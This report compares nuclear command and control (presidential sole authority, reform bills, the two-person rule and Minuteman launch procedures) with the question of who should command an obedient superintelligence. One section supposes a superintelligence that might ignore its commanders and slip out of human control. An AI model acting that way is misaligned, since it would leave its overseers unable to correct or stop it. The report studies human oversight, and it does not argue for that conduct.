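# Nuclear command and control as a precedent for commanding superintelligence

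## The question and the terms it needs

Nuclear command and control is the people, rules and machines through which a state orders the use of its nuclear weapons and keeps everyone else from using them. Each state that built these weapons had to decide who may give the order, who else must agree, and what happens if the leader is dead. Similar questions arise for a superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

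Suppose somebody builds a superintelligence and it obeys orders. Like a missile force, it then has a commander, meaning the person or body whose orders it treats as valid. The question is whether that commander should be one person or several people who must agree before an order counts, and whether the command of nuclear weapons offers any guidance.

Nuclear command is an appealing precedent because a nuclear arsenal can decide the fate of a civilization, and a handful of people hold the power to use it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state that alone possessed a superintelligence could similarly reshape world affairs on its own terms. The nuclear states have also had some eighty years of practice at controlling their weapons. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein 2019), an essay by a historian of nuclear weapons, traces the American arrangement back to 10 August 1945, when President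 Truman forbade further atomic bombing without his explicit authority.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't prove the command systems work, because it could be luck as much as good design. Wellerstein complains that people dismiss his question by arguing, roughly, that nothing has gone badly wrong so far, and he thinks they overestimate how stable the systems have been. He adds that nearly all his examples are American, partly because the United States has released far more doctrine, testimony and declassified documents than any other nuclear power. People who cite "the nuclear precedent" on command are therefore mostly citing American practice.

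### What AI researchers have borrowed from nuclear history

Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history, but mostly for purposes other than the study of command and control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some go back to the 1940s, to the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and to the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Others deal with strategy between rival states, including Hendrycks et al.'s proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. Many cover treaties and inspection, and Hatz cites ten that discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear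 facilities, as a model. The rest discuss what a domestic AI regulator could learn from nuclear safety regulation and liability law.

Hatz's review has no category for command. The closest it comes is a passing reference to "Permissive Action Links for AI". A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. But the work Hatz cites for this, by Jeffrey Ding, is about the conditions under which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, and how much trust such sharing requires. In describing that work, Hatz does not discuss who should hold the code.

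Part of this gap may come from the way Hatz searched. The review's listed search terms include "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", but none refers to command. Hatz also excluded works that argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular uses of AI, such as military decision support. The review could therefore have missed a paper on chains of command. Still, Wellerstein found a similar shortage in academic work on nuclear command and control, which has seldom made the concentration of authority at the top its main subject, so there is little existing work to draw on.

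Critics object that AI and nuclear weapons differ too much for lessons to carry over. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts, helps identify what will not work and widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy does not suit AI.

The usual objections also carry different weight when the subject is command. Software is hard to detect and count, which is a serious problem for inspectors but a minor one for a government deciding which of its officials may give orders. Private industry's role is a bigger problem. States controlled the bomb almost from the start, but companies build the leading AI systems, so the first commander of a superintelligence might be a chief executive, which has no nuclear precedent. A superintelligence would also act all the time, whereas a weapon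 is idle until someone gives an order. Finally, Hatz draws on Toby Ord's study of the atomic bomb to point out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, which limits any argument from it. Nobody can test, for example, how the Cold War would have gone if every launch order had needed a second signature.

### Authority, control and the always/never dilemma

Release authority is the recognised power to give a valid order to use nuclear weapons. Under sole authority, one person holds this power and can use it without anyone else's consent, as the American president can. The alternative is a k-of-n rule, under which an order is valid when at least k of n named holders approve it. Sole authority is equivalent to a 1-of-1 rule, while a 2-of-3 rule would let any two of three ministers order a strike.

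Holders of release authority can also predelegate it, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The usual reason is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the holders of release authority before they can give an order. Wellerstein separates these matters from his own question, which is whether one person or many should hold authority in the first place. The separation is also useful for AI, because a government could decide that two people must command a superintelligence together without deciding what happens when one of them dies.

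The next two terms describe what a command system has to achieve. Positive control is assurance that the forces will use their weapons when a valid order comes, and negative control is assurance that nobody will use them without one. (Wellerstein defines positive control differently, to mean that only the holder of authority can issue an order to use the weapons.) Every nuclear state wants both kinds of assurance, but they conflict. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always work when someone with authority orders their use and never work otherwise.

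The coded lock is an example. It serves "never" because neither a thief who steals the warhead nor a crew that decides to start a war by itself can arm it. But if an enemy's first strike destroys the headquarters that holds the codes, a crew might receive a valid order by radio but not the code needed to carry it out. Removing the lock fixes this, but then a thief could arm the warhead. The two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in any act that gives access to a weapon or launches it, involves the same tension. Wellerstein notes that military commanders have at times resisted such measures, especially technical ones, out of concern that an enemy would take the threat of retaliation less seriously.

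Neither kind of control protects anyone from the commander. Suppose a president, under pressure and badly advised, orders a strike that most of the people who must carry it out think is a terrible mistake. The order is valid, so if the forces carry it out, positive control has worked and negative control has not failed. Guarding against this case takes something more, such as a second person who must consent to the order. Wellerstein places such a veto somewhere between the two concepts, and observes that requiring a second person's consent is in practice also a form of negative control. The requirement can also be described as a change to what counts as a valid order.

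This last case seems to matter most for an obedient superintelligence, one that carries out the orders of whoever people recognise as its commander. A system that carried out every valid order and no others would completely solve the always/never dilemma, but it would be no safer than the person or people giving the orders.

### One order, from the leader to the crew

The phrase "finger on the button" combines two things that following a single order through the American system helps to separate. Wellerstein has reconstructed the path such an order takes, as far as public sources allow.

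The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He may consult the secretary of defense and anyone else he likes, but he needs nobody's consent. His order goes to a senior officer, either the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The order must then be authenticated, which means checking that it really comes from someone with release authority. This check does not assess whether the order is wise. The officer sends the order through a network of satellites, computers and people to the crews of the bombers, submarines and missile silos, who carry it out.

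In this chain, the president has the authority to order a launch but cannot physically perform one. The crew can launch the weapon if its equipment works and it has any codes the weapon needs, but it has no authority to decide whether to launch. An executor is anyone between the commander and the weapon whose acts the order depends on, including the crew. Executors have no formal veto in this scheme, though the senior officer could still refuse, at his peril, to pass the order on.

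American doctrine has separate names for the authority over nuclear operations and the means of exercising it, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) explains. Nuclear command and control, or NC2, is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. NC3, where the third C stands for communications, consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The doctrine lists five functions for NC2: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to execute it. Release authority belongs to only one of these functions. It is a small part of the whole enterprise, though everything else exists to inform its use or carry out the resulting orders.

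As with nuclear weapons, the people entitled to command a superintelligence would differ from the people able to command it. An engineer with the right credentials might be able to instruct a system that the law had placed under a president or a board. A rule about who may command the system is only as effective as the arrangements that stop everyone else from commanding it. For nuclear weapons, those arrangements took decades to develop.

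### AI inside nuclear command

This report is about how people could command a superintelligence, and it uses nuclear command and control as a source of experience. Most current writing on AI and nuclear command is instead about whether AI should help to detect attacks, advise leaders or launch weapons.

The official statements concern the first question. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement. Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, made it American policy that AI should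 not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi made a broader agreement in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it.

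All three keep a human in the decision, but none specifies which human or how many. A president who orders a strike alone, over the objections of every adviser present, satisfies all three.

American law has come a little closer to addressing who commands advanced AI. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and that the report must include a strategy for governing advanced AI with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse". As of 30 June 2026, they could find no public sign of whether the committee existed. The topics they list do not include who may give such a system orders, though the committee could address this under governance.

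### The assumption of obedience

Everything so far assumes that the superintelligence obeys its commander. Many people who build these systems doubt that it would. One of them is Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*. In a November 2026 essay reported by VOA, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

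If Wang is right, the choice of commander matters far less. Requiring two people to agree on an order achieves very little if the system ignores them both. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two dangers. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and a state that keeps control of a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its rivals. Research that makes AI systems more obedient reduces the first danger but not the second, which then depends on who gives the orders. Systems might also obey most instructions but not all. In that case the choice of commander would still matter somewhat, if only because somebody must have the authority to order the system to stop.

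## The American president's sole authority to order nuclear use

Sole authority lets the American president order the use of any weapon in the nuclear arsenal, at any time and for any reason. President Truman took the decision away from his generals because he wanted the bombing of Japan to stop, when no other country had a nuclear weapon. Only later did people defend sole authority on grounds of speed, now the usual argument, since enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour.

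### How the decision came to the president

Truman had little part in the order that destroyed Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to a directive that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, drafted in July 1945. The secretary of war and George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it. It ordered General Carl Spaatz, the commander of the strategic air forces, to bomb one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The bombing could therefore continue without another decision from Washington. Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference".

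On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender that morning. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and he disliked killing "all those kids". Until that day, the bombing would have continued unless the president stopped it, but now any further atomic attack required his order.

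The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 deals with custody of the bombs, though it is often cited as the law behind sole authority. It moved the bombs from the army to a commission of five civilians whom the president appointed, and it let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Wellerstein points out that handing over a weapon differs from permitting its use. Truman eventually transferred some weapons to the military but never gave permission to use them. The White House blurred the difference in November 1950, when it announced that by law only the president could authorize the use of the bomb.

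Custody mattered a great deal in the early years because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could detonate it. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed for military custody, and Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. Six days later Truman told defence officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it killed women, children and unarmed people. In September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the "Chief Executive" alone. The codified rule began with that policy paper, and the Defense Department reaffirmed the rule as policy in 2024.

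Truman had some reason to distrust his officers. In *The President's Weapon*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Nichols recounts that when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, Major General Orvil Anderson wanted an order to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme at once. The Air Force removed Anderson from his post, but other influential people shared his view.

Britain also lost its veto over American nuclear use. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against a third party without the other's consent, in effect a 2-of-2 rule between governments. The 1946 Act ended that agreement. In 1950, after Truman spoke publicly of considering the bomb in Korea, Prime Minister Attlee flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. He got only a statement that Truman hoped to keep him informed. In a 1951 paper, the State Department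 defended the president's freedom to order the use of atomic weapons.

Missiles completed the change. Nichols dates it from 1959, when the time a president might have to decide began to shrink from hours to minutes. Eisenhower dealt with the same pressure partly by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Even Kennedy was unsure of his powers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reproduces his 1962 question to his military advisers about whether he could launch an immediate strike on the Communist bloc without first consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs. They said he could. That same year, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that he had it because of history.

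Lawyers and historians still disagree about the source of the president's authority to order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Wellerstein argues that the Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress, that no statute sets a procedure for nuclear use, and that the legal arguments came after the practice, to justify it. The disagreement matters for reform because Congress may be unable to limit the authority by statute if it belongs to the office. Congress would have more room to limit it if it rests on policy, as would a president willing to restrict his own power.

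### From warning to launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who once worked on the National Security Council staff, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. The system's designers had the first case in mind.

Much of the advice a president gets on nuclear use comes long before a crisis. He issues or inherits written guidance on what the weapons are for. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this into more detailed instructions, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. Knight-Boyle says this produces a set of strike options in a "black book" that always stays near the president.

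In an attack, satellites would detect the heat of the missile engines almost at once. Ground radars could confirm the attack about ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. Officers compare the satellite and radar data because the two systems rely on different physics and are unlikely to fail in the same way. The warning centres then open a conference that begins with junior staff and adds more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately.

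The president would get advice in the conference. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief him on the options, and the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would add their views if he asked, though some of them might be asleep, dead or out of contact. Once he wants to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre opens a more formal decision conference. Nobody in either conference has a vote on whether to use nuclear weapons.

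A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a book of nuclear strike options in a briefcase called the "football". Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense to use in a hurry, so planners simplified it, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the result to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can also decline to act, or ask Strategic Command for an option that isn't in the book. Planners could prepare a small strike fairly quickly, though lawyers would still review it, but a large one with new objectives would take too long.

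To give the order, the president proves his identity by reading a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit". The code does not arm anything. Nichols writes that another official in the room, probably the secretary of defense, must also confirm the president's identity, while the Union of Concerned Scientists maintains that no other official need take part. On either account, the secretary does not decide whether the order is justified. Wellerstein notes that William Perry, a former secretary, has confirmed that the role is advisory and that a determined president could bypass it. Many people used to believe that the order had to go through the secretary, who could refuse to pass it on. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then the secretary, reportedly told officers to check with him before obeying Nixon, but he had no legal authority to intervene. An earlier edition of the congressional primer, quoted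 by the Federation of American Scientists, said that the president does not need Congress's agreement either.

The command centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute or two. Crews could launch land-based missiles about two minutes after receiving the message and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall a missile once it has launched.

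A missile from Russia takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach the United States, but the steps before the decision leave the president only about ten minutes to decide, perhaps less. Missiles from a submarine in the Atlantic could, by Nichols's figures, hit the White House seven or eight minutes after detection, and confirming the launch could take five to seven of those minutes. The president would then have at most three minutes to decide, and possibly none.

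When the president raises the use of nuclear weapons, rather than the military alerting the president to an attack, no incoming strike limits the time to decide. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all, and that the right response is to ask for more information rather than to say no. Officers must refuse an unlawful order, but many terrible orders could be lawful. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, gives the example of a proportionate strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians and demonstrably saves 170 million Americans. He worries more about a president who is erratic during a war than about one who goes mad in peacetime.

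### Four arguments for a single decision-maker

Wellerstein reviews four arguments for giving the power to one person, and he doesn't find them equally convincing.

The most familiar argument for sole authority is speed. If an incoming attack will destroy American missiles in their silos, somebody has to decide within minutes whether to fire them, and a committee might be too slow. Wellerstein accepts that this is a serious concern, especially for countries such as India and Pakistan. But the argument only applies if a country must fire before the enemy's warheads land. Perry and Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, have argued that the United States could absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards.

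The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that a president would have time to consult others before ordering nuclear use. This is true of a president considering first use, and also of one responding to a small attack, which could not disarm the country. Even a huge Russian strike would miss the submarines at sea, which could retaliate hours or days later. In 2017, the group counted China among the states capable only of a small attack, which is less safe to assume now. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, expects China to have about a thousand weapons by 2030. The submarines would still survive an attack by an arsenal of that size.

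Haste, then, mainly protects the land-based missiles. Weaver thinks they matter most on an ordinary day, when the bombers are not on alert and only some of the submarines are at sea. In a crisis the military would already have sent out more submarines and readied the bombers, so losing the silos would matter less. The argument from speed therefore depends on the case of a massive surprise attack in peacetime, and on whether saving the missiles is worth the risk of firing them at a false alarm. It is a decent reason for letting one person decide how to respond in that situation, but it doesn't explain why one person should also be able to start a nuclear war.

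The deterrence argument for sole authority is that an enemy may doubt the threat of retaliation if several people must agree, or may hope to paralyse the country by killing one of them. Wellerstein answers that nuclear states already accept complications such as coded locks, and that a rule requiring several people could revert to one person if the others could not be reached. Killing one of them would then achieve little. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which draws on a study of the nine nuclear states, found no evidence that adversaries regard collective decisions as less credible. This finding carries some weight, but governments seldom publish what they think of an enemy's resolve, and no attack has tested either arrangement.

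Some people also think that one person should make the decision alone. Wellerstein traces the idea to Plato's claim that a ship must have one captain, and notes that Plato went on to recommend dictatorship. He would rather consult the research on group size, which goes back to the sociologist Georg Simmel in 1908. One of Wellerstein's colleagues summarizes it as showing that two people can get things done, but three or more get in the way. If that holds for nuclear decisions, it is an argument against committees but not against involving a second person. Nichols argues for a single decision-maker only in retaliation, where he thinks groupthink under time pressure could be as dangerous as one person's panic. Neither cites evidence from nuclear decisions, so the question is hard to settle.

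The original argument for sole authority was civilian control. Wellerstein, borrowing an image from the strategist Paul Bracken, describes the president as a safety catch on a trigger that the military might be too ready to pull. He agrees with the aim and thinks the fear was probably justified at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times held back more warlike advisers. Today American officers rarely call for nuclear use, and critics worry more about the president. The argument's main weakness is that two civilians provide civilian control just as well as one. People who trust the generals to stop a reckless president have given up on civilian control without saying so, because they are giving soldiers a veto.

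### Proposals for a second signature

Reformers have mostly tried to require the president to get someone else's consent. Their proposals differ in whose consent is needed and when the requirement applies.

| Proposal | Who must consent | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dellums, 1972 | Congress | First use, except in response to nuclear use by others |
| Stone, 1975 | A majority of about a dozen congressional leaders | First use |
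| Markey and Lieu, 2017 and 2025 | Congress, in a declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike | First use |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The next two people in the line of succession | Any use, unless they cannot be reached in time |
| Betts and Waxman, 2017 | The secretary of defense, on validity, and the attorney general, on legality | Any use, except under enemy attack |

The attraction of Representative Ron Dellums's bill is that it relies on Congress, which is elected and already holds the power to declare war. Wellerstein doubts that Congress would ever agree to a nuclear first strike, so he regards the bill as, in effect, a ban on first use. Its opponents can therefore object to it as one. Dumbacher notes that allies without their own nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its weapons against enemies who inflict extreme damage.

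Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, tried to make the group manageable by naming party leaders and senior members of the relevant committees. It still looks unwieldy, and gathering these people to discuss a nuclear strike could cause an international crisis. They might not restrain the president either. According to a later analysis of Stone's plan, members of Congress are often more bellicose than the president.

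Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have introduced their bill repeatedly since 2017. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the main clauses of the current version, which would bar federal spending on a first-use strike without a declaration of war. A strike would count as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. This would give those two officials a part in retaliation as well. The wording may also rule out firing on warning alone, before anything has exploded, though a lawyer could argue that missiles in flight are already a strike.

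Knight-Boyle objects that presidents often go to war without asking Congress, and that the bill makes no provision for a war already under way. On 28 February 2026, for example, the United States and Israel attacked Iran without congressional authorization. According to KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026), the White House only notified eight senior members of Congress shortly beforehand. A president used to acting this way might also order a nuclear strike without a declaration of war. Sirota answers that the bill would also give military leaders grounds to reject an order that came without proof of authorization. It might, but the country would then be relying on officers again to stop a president.

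Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists would require the agreement of the next two people in the presidential line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of them, which avoids a weakness that Knight-Boyle sees in naming the secretary of defense, whom the president appoints. She also objects that requiring anyone else's agreement may leave the country unable to respond to an attack if that person disagrees with the president. This objection is harder to meet, because the proposal restores the president's sole authority only when the others cannot be reached, and not when they refuse. She also doubts that such a veto would survive a constitutional challenge.

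Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose a more modest check, under which the secretary of defense would certify that the order is valid and the attorney general would certify that it is legal. Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill in 2025 that would require the secretary to certify both points to Congress before a first strike. Knight-Boyle expects disputes over whether the country is under attack, and therefore whether the requirement applies. Wellerstein makes the more basic objection that lawyers can find a legal justification for a rash strike, so a certificate of legality would be little evidence that the strike was a good idea.

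Lewis and Tertrais would leave the president's power intact but have Congress require him, when time allows, to confer with the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before ordering nuclear use. This would probably slow an impulsive president down, though it wouldn't stop one who was determined to go ahead after hearing their advice.

Others would remove the need for haste. Blair proposes phasing out the weapons that a country must use quickly or lose, including land-based missiles. Perry and his co-author Tom Collina would take those missiles off alert. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail when crews restart them. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that the side that finished first would be tempted to strike.

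After reviewing most of these ideas, Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available while nuclear weapons exist, which she means as a criticism of keeping them. Wellerstein thinks it dangerous to entrust the decision to any one person. Knight-Boyle's practical objections are strongest when the country is under attack. They are weaker when the president wants to strike first, because a delay or deadlock would then only hold up or prevent the start of a nuclear war. Nichols also separates the two cases, leaving retaliation to the president and making first use a matter for political debate. His position seems to fit the evidence about how much time there is to decide better than either extreme.

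### The state of legislation in 2026

Congress has not adopted any of this. Markey and six other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) in January 2025, and it went to the Foreign Relations Committee. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion piece supporting such a law, reported early in 2026 that no hearings had been held. Markey also drafted an amendment, *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), to add the restriction to the fiscal 2026 defence authorization bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

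The war with Iran has not made Congress much more assertive. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* recounts that the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging the president's war powers in Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 in protest over the war, and the bill was still stalled when Congress left at the end of September. Public opinion is less of an obstacle, since 61 percent of Americans told pollsters they were uncomfortable with sole authority. Dumbacher still thinks the first-strike bills are unlikely to advance, though she considers limits on a first strike more achievable than changes to retaliation.

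### The lesson for a superintelligence

The argument from speed would support a single commander of a superintelligence only if an emergency, such as an attack by a rival's system, left minutes to decide, as missiles in flight do. Even then it would justify one person's authority only for the emergency, and most orders to such a system could presumably wait for a second opinion. The argument for civilian control does not depend on missiles. Truman worried that the people who handled the weapon would decide when to use it, and for an AI system those people would include engineers and company executives as well as officers. That is a good reason to give command to someone who answers to the public, but it doesn't require a single commander, because two elected officials who had to agree would address Truman's worry just as well.

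## The two-person rule

An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, but the people who carry out the order almost never work alone. The two-person rule covers anyone who handles a nuclear weapon or the equipment that launches it. It is meant to keep one reckless or mistaken person from doing much harm.

### What the regulations require

The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain designated components. Both must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. A guard who watches a technician open a warhead but doesn't know what the technician should be touching would not count as the second person.

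US Air Force regulations call this the Two-Person Concept. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies it to "no-lone zones", where nobody may work alone. A violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone could tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could do anything dangerous in the meantime. Anyone who sees a colleague do something unauthorised must step in at once.

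People may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that threatens lives or the security of a weapon, or when the safety rules for a particular weapon allow it. The 2013 instruction forbids pilots with only interim certification to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot could fly one alone. But even in an emergency, no one may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

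### A launch from a Minuteman capsule

The Minuteman III is the American land-based nuclear missile. A squadron has fifty of them in silos and five underground launch control centres, or capsules, with two officers on duty in each. Each crew is primarily responsible for ten missiles but can monitor and command all fifty.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former capsule that is now a historic site. An alarm sounded and a coded message came over a speaker. After verifying that the message was genuine, the officers unlocked a small red safe and each took out a launch key. They strapped themselves into their chairs, the commander called out the codes, and the deputy repeated them. Then they turned their keys together. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both at once.

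Officers in today's capsules sit side by side. Wiese's Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, explains that the crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which is too many for one person to turn alone. Before that, the crew must unlock the missile with a code. Under the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), both officers must authenticate the order before they send either the unlocking command or the launch command.

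Even then the missile does not normally launch. The key turn counts as one vote, and a launch takes two votes from two separate crews, so at least four people have to act. At Delta One the second vote could also come from an airborne command centre.

The safety rules suggest that one crew can launch by itself after a delay, although Wiese quotes an officer who says it can't. A single vote starts a timer, which the Air Force must set to at least 30 minutes so that other capsules have time to notice the vote and cancel it. If nobody cancels it, the missile can apparently launch on that one vote when the timer runs out. This is probably so that a surviving crew could still carry out the order if an attack destroyed the other four capsules. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set a minimum of six hours for one version of the system.

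Suppose both officers in one capsule decide to start a war and have somehow obtained the code. Their vote starts the timer. The other crews see an unauthorised launch command and must immediately begin to inhibit it, which a single capsule can do. If the order is genuine and one crew tries to block it, several other capsules acting together can override that crew, according to Wiese. This is a fairly good answer to the always/never dilemma, because one crew can neither start a war quickly nor stop the squadron from carrying out a valid order.

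This safeguard only works if the crew of a second capsule is watching, so the rules require at least two capsules to be able to monitor and inhibit every missile. When only one could do so, the 1996 edition normally required its launch codes to be removed, so that its crew could stop a launch but not order one. In a crisis the codes could stay, but a second crew had to join the first as soon as the situation allowed, making four people in the capsule.

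Launching a missile from a submarine takes more people than the two officers needed in a capsule, and Wellerstein mentions that some command systems use three-person rules.

### What the second person has to be like

Having two people in the room helps only if each can recognise a wrong act and is willing to stop it. The armed forces therefore screen everyone who has access to nuclear weapons, under what they used to call the Personnel Reliability Program. Wiese describes it as a check that people are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. The Air Force uses it to exclude both officers who might launch without an order and officers who might not turn their keys when ordered. The second officer's job is to check the first officer's conduct, and the Air Force selects people who will not second-guess the president.

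*Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes two to three months of instruction for missile crew officers in classrooms and launch simulators at Vandenberg in California, followed by another month or two at their own base before operational duty. Crews then return to the simulator every month. Inspectors must visit each unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons at least once every 24 months, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

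The regulations are also meant to keep the two people independent. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and someone who controls entry to a no-lone zone cannot act as the second person for a colleague inside. Other rules divide knowledge. The US Air Force's 2023 rules forbid any individual, or any team of code couriers, to hold a combination of codes that reveals what someone needs to enable or launch a weapon. A Department of Defense directive bars people from two-person teams with access to a weapon if they have "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards.

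A smaller rule follows the same logic. One officer in a capsule may sleep while the other keeps watch, but both must normally be awake when there is a visitor. The rule exempts visits by certain senior commanders, provided that they have never had access to studies of unauthorised launches and do not know the current unlock codes. The Air Force evidently worries about a visitor who knows how to get around the safeguards and has only one officer to deal with.

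### Failures that both people share

These precautions are better suited to catching one bad officer than to correcting a bad habit everyone shares. The best-documented example is sleeping on duty. According to Blair (2015), who once served on a launch crew, officers had always done it, although the rule at the time required two people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. He says the Air Force chose to ignore it. Each officer presumably had little reason to report the other, since both wanted the sleep.

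In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, made the practice of napping on alert official. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and it allowed the naps because each crew would be on alert more often. To replace some of the protection that a second officer provided while awake, it relied on a coded lock. It removed the code that enabled the missiles from the capsules, and from then on crews would receive it only as part of a launch order.

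Blair wrote this openly hostile account to rebut an Air Force statement to Congress. His explanation for the change is well supported, because he quotes the command's own declassified history, which describes the new equipment as a way to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". His claim that crews had been sleeping all along rests on his word, though it would explain why the command thought crews would value being allowed to nap.

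Crews later broke the looser rule too. Both officers must be awake when the capsule's blast door is open, since an intruder would otherwise have to overcome only one person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, citing an Associated Press report, describes two cases in 2013, at Minot in April and at Malmstrom in May, in which crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished the commander and the deputy in both cases. The second officer was present each time, as the rule requires, but didn't prevent the violation.

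It is hard to know how common such lapses are. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, some of them intentional violations of safety rules. The list also includes mechanical failures of handling equipment, so the total is a poor measure of how often the two-person rule failed.

Separate capsules can also fail together. On 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had a disruption in communications between all five of its capsules and its fifty missiles. It lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the evidence at the time pointed to a failed part. The queries that capsules send to check on each missile had fallen out of sequence and jammed the channel. An Air Force spokesman said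 the public was never in danger, and there is no sign that a launch was close. But the system relies on each capsule being able to monitor the others, and one fault interfered with all five.

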